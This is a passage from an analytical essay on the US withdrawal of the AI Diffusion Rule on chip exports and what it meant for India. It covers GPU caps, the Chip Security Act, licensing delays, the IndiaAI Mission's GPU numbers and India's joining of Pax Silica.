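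Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and the bureau promised a replacement. Kessler wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries", so access still depended on trust, but he did not say which countries qualified. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US law. It also published advice on spotting buyers who might divert American chips to China.

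A press release cannot repeal a US regulation. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. GAO also found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It noted that BIS had published two versions of its statement, and that BIS "announced" a rescission on the web page but only "initiated" one in the PDF.

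GAO wrote that it knew of no steps towards a formal repeal. But according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a rule, apparently the one meant to repeal parts of the framework, to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it in March. GAO may have missed this because it relied on answers Commerce gave in January.

Pillsbury, an American law firm, warned exporters that they still ran some legal risk, since the government has five years to bring a case. The risk to Indian buyers was remote, but they were free of the caps only because BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule, an instruction it could have reversed in another press release.

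The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the bureau kept the worldwide reach of its controls over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. Those chips therefore remain subject to US export law when they go to India, even if the sale needs no licence.

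### Whether Indian pressure mattered

Reports of the withdrawal named the American companies that had opposed the rule but mentioned foreign governments only as a group. Business Standard's *US Rescinds Curbs on AI Chip Exports* (2025) referred to objections from US allies, Nvidia and Oracle. Value the Markets' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* described strong opposition from chipmakers and the countries ranked under the rule. A week earlier, Brad Smith of Microsoft had told a Senate hearing that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI.

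India was one of those nations, and Abhishek Singh had spoken of talks with Washington. But the withdrawal freed every second-tier country at once, from Poland to Yemen, so it does not look like a concession to India. Trump was more visibly focused on the Gulf states. He was touring the Middle East that week, and *From Diffusion to Discretion* (Pradhan, 2025), a brief for MP-IDSA, pointed to the chip deals Trump announced there with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Saudi deal alone allowed Nvidia to sell 18,000 advanced GPUs.

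The change of administration was probably the main reason for the rule's withdrawal. Trump's officials had no stake in Biden's rule, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported on 8 May that they had already signalled that they intended to repeal it. Indian diplomacy may have added to the pressure, but the rule would very probably have been withdrawn without it.

### Relief and doubt in India

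India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* called the rule's withdrawal a major relief for cloud providers and data-centre operators. Piyush Somani, chief executive of the cloud company ESDS, said that India's AI demand had grown more than fivefold in 18 months and that the country needed advanced chips immediately. He warned against relying on foreign cloud platforms, because Indian data might leave the country unintentionally. The article repeated the error that the cap was 50,000 GPUs a year.

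At Somani's growth rate, the cap would soon have mattered. If India's estimated 25,000 advanced GPUs in early 2025 had grown fivefold in 18 months, the country would have added 100,000, twice its allocation. But demand for computing does not translate directly into chip purchases, and Somani was in the business of selling computing.

The Takshashila Institution thought the caps were far above current demand and that Indian companies could have obtained all the chips they wanted for the next few years. It still welcomed the repeal as good for India's strategic autonomy because it worried about the rule's indirect effects. Multinational companies' large engineering offices in India, known as global capability centres, might have had to seek permission for chips or found the country allocation already used up. Takshashila expected companies to respond by moving their most advanced work to first-tier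 countries, and Indian talent and investment to follow. It gave no estimate of the loss, but the concern is reasonable, since companies consider their future need for GPUs when choosing where to build a laboratory.

Takshashila also suggested that the government could now reconsider buying GPUs for a national computing programme, because companies were free to get their own. This advice is in some tension with its prediction that an "era of export controls" would continue, since a government that expects new restrictions has some reason to buy chips before those restrictions take effect.

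Pradhan was less relieved, and thought the sudden withdrawal left importers uncertain. She expected that new regulations would probably keep preconditions without formal tiers. Washington might still favour countries according to their relationship with the United States, their ability to monitor chips, or their value in containing Chinese influence. Pradhan described a shift from quotas to a system based on monitoring and intelligence, in which a country could buy chips freely if it helped to prevent their diversion.

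Both institutes were worried about the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, a week after Senator Tom Cotton introduced a similar bill. The act would require advanced chips to contain a means of tracking their location, and exporters would have to tell the US government if someone diverted or tampered with them. Takshashila objected to the expense and the surveillance, and argued that the bill would damage the autonomy of friendly countries too. Pradhan expected it to make imports from the United States more expensive.

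Unlike the rule's caps, tracking need not rank India below Japan, but it would let Washington monitor hardware that an Indian company had already bought. It could also weaken the case for caps, which BIS had justified partly by the difficulty of knowing where chips went after the sale. India Business & Trade wrote as if chipmakers already had to track every shipment, although BIS had so far only issued guidance. Deepika Giri of the market research company IDC told the publication that licence keys, like those for software, might be more practical than disabling the chips of unlicensed users. Such keys would also give the supplier continuing control over the chip.

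### Fixed caps and official discretion

An Indian company could use the published caps to estimate how many chips it might be able to import in 2027, and it could see that India ranked below eighteen other countries. When officials decide on each sale separately, no public list places India in a second tier, but buyers have much less information to plan with. Officials can change their criteria without notice, and a delay may be known only to the companies involved.

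O'Melveny, another law firm, expected the Trump administration to negotiate with countries individually, taking trade and foreign policy into account as well as security. India might then have got better terms than Poland or Singapore, but its chip supply might also have become tied to a dispute over farm tariffs.

Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* (2026) argued that this kind of discretion was already hurting India. By its account, Washington had replaced the tiers with ad hoc review of each licence, largely under Kessler's personal control and without published criteria. BIS had lost 20% of its employees in a year, and approvals that once took weeks were taking months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* also found that licensing had slowed, and added that Washington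 was increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool.

The argument is stronger for defence technology, which Just Security was mainly discussing, than for AI chips. Just Security did not name an Indian company that had waited for a GPU licence. BIS went back to enforcing its chip controls from before January 2025, which had not generally covered sales to India. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS reminded exporters of these controls in May 2026, pointing to the licences needed for companies based in China. Most Indian buyers therefore seem to have been able to buy chips without a cap or case-by-case licensing, as long as Washington did not change the policy.

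That uncertainty was Pranay Kotasthane's main complaint in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, an April 2026 brief from the Takshashila Institution. He wrote that India does not benefit when access to chips depends on "the policy mood of the US administration", and considered the volatility a strategic risk in itself. His account of sales to China shows how quickly US policy could change. In April 2025 Washington banned the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed sales again in July, and in January 2026 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received a 25% surcharge. An Indian company planning a data centre also has to guess what Washington will permit when the building is ready.

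A published rule gives only limited protection against this. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, so a company that had planned around the 2027 caps would have had to redo its plans. The rule also let officials decide whether to double India's allocation and which companies qualified for national validated end user (NVEU) status. An Indian company could count on the small-order exemption, but it would have needed US government approval for a very large cluster under either system.

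Kotasthane recommended that India fund software that helps AI programs run on different makes of chip. Most Indian developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and rewriting their work for a competitor's hardware is costly. Just Security reported that Indian defence companies were already building "chip-agnostic" systems that could run on older or Indian-made processors. Such software would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia more than its dependence on Washington, because the main alternatives to Nvidia are also American and Kotasthane rejected Chinese AI hardware on security grounds. Real independence would also require competitive chips from outside the US and China.

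### GPUs in India after May 2025

The IndiaAI Mission had offers of 18,693 GPUs in February 2025. MeitY put the total at about 34,000 by the end of May and 38,231 by March 2026. Most of the increase came from a round of bidding that began before the rule was withdrawn. The programme added only about 4,000 GPUs in the ten months after May, so the end of the caps did not start a rush of public buying.

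These figures make it possible to test Takshashila's judgement that the caps would not have hurt. Setting aside the 14,461 GPUs already installed in February 2025 leaves

38,231 − 14,461 = 23,770

If each of the GPUs that might have counted against the country allocation had the power of an H100, together they would have used 48% of it. If all of them had been B200s, which are 2.2 times as powerful, they would have equalled about 52,300 H100s, slightly more than the allocation. Given the mission's mix of chips, the share was probably nearer 48%. The public programme would have fitted under the cap, but it could have left private companies with only half of the allocation until the end of 2027.

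Members of Parliament complained that cost and supply were the constraint on Indian AI computing, and both problems can arise without export controls. Indian companies compete with much richer buyers for the same Nvidia chips, and they also need electricity and buildings. Kotasthane put India's data-centre capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of China's or America's or less, and thought that electricity regulation was slowing its growth. Indian companies may well be "starving for compute access", as Just Security put it, but a shortage is not evidence that American licensing caused it.

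In March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI released a model with 105 billion parameters, or weights, which it had trained on the mission's chips, mainly for Indian languages. Sarvam also published the weights. Kotasthane called it the first Indian model of that size trained from scratch. It was smaller than the leading American models, and a developer could have built it with far fewer chips than the rule would have allowed India to import.

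The withdrawal will have helped the biggest private projects far more than the IndiaAI Mission if they are built as announced. ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, cites Google's plan to invest $15 billion in a gigawatt-scale AI centre at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. A centre of that size could hold some 670,000 H100s. Under the rule's 7% limit, Google would have needed about 9.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide before it could fill the site. Reliance's project at Jamnagar would have run into the lower ceiling for NVEU companies.

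### The trade framework and Pax Silica

In February 2026, thirteen months after Washington issued the rule limiting India's imports of AI chips, the two countries published a framework for an interim trade agreement. They undertook to increase trade in technology products significantly, including GPUs and other data-centre goods. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years.

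The framework did not set a quantity of GPUs or exempt India from future controls. It followed a trade dispute in which American tariffs on Indian goods had reached 50%. There is no evidence that Washington held back AI chips during that dispute, but including GPUs in a trade agreement made it easier to imagine their use as leverage in a future one.

India was also left out of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Washington launched the group in December 2025. Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, said membership would have benefited India and linked the country's absence to the decline in relations between Modi and Trump. As an opponent of Modi, he had reason to blame him. Ramesh complained about India's exclusion but did not object to Washington choosing the members.

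In January 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that Washington would invite India to join the group. India signed its declaration on 20 February, during an international AI summit in New Delhi, about ten weeks after the group's launch. India had waited far longer for the nuclear delisting.

Kotasthane saw membership as a way to secure chips, chip-design software and manufacturing equipment, but noted that it did not guarantee India any particular volume or price. He wanted Indian negotiators to prioritize those terms within the group, along with access to cloud computing and AI models. He also said India should refuse to join a coalition against the release of open models in exchange. Chinese companies publish some of the best open models, and Indian developers can run them on American chips without depending on an American company for the model.
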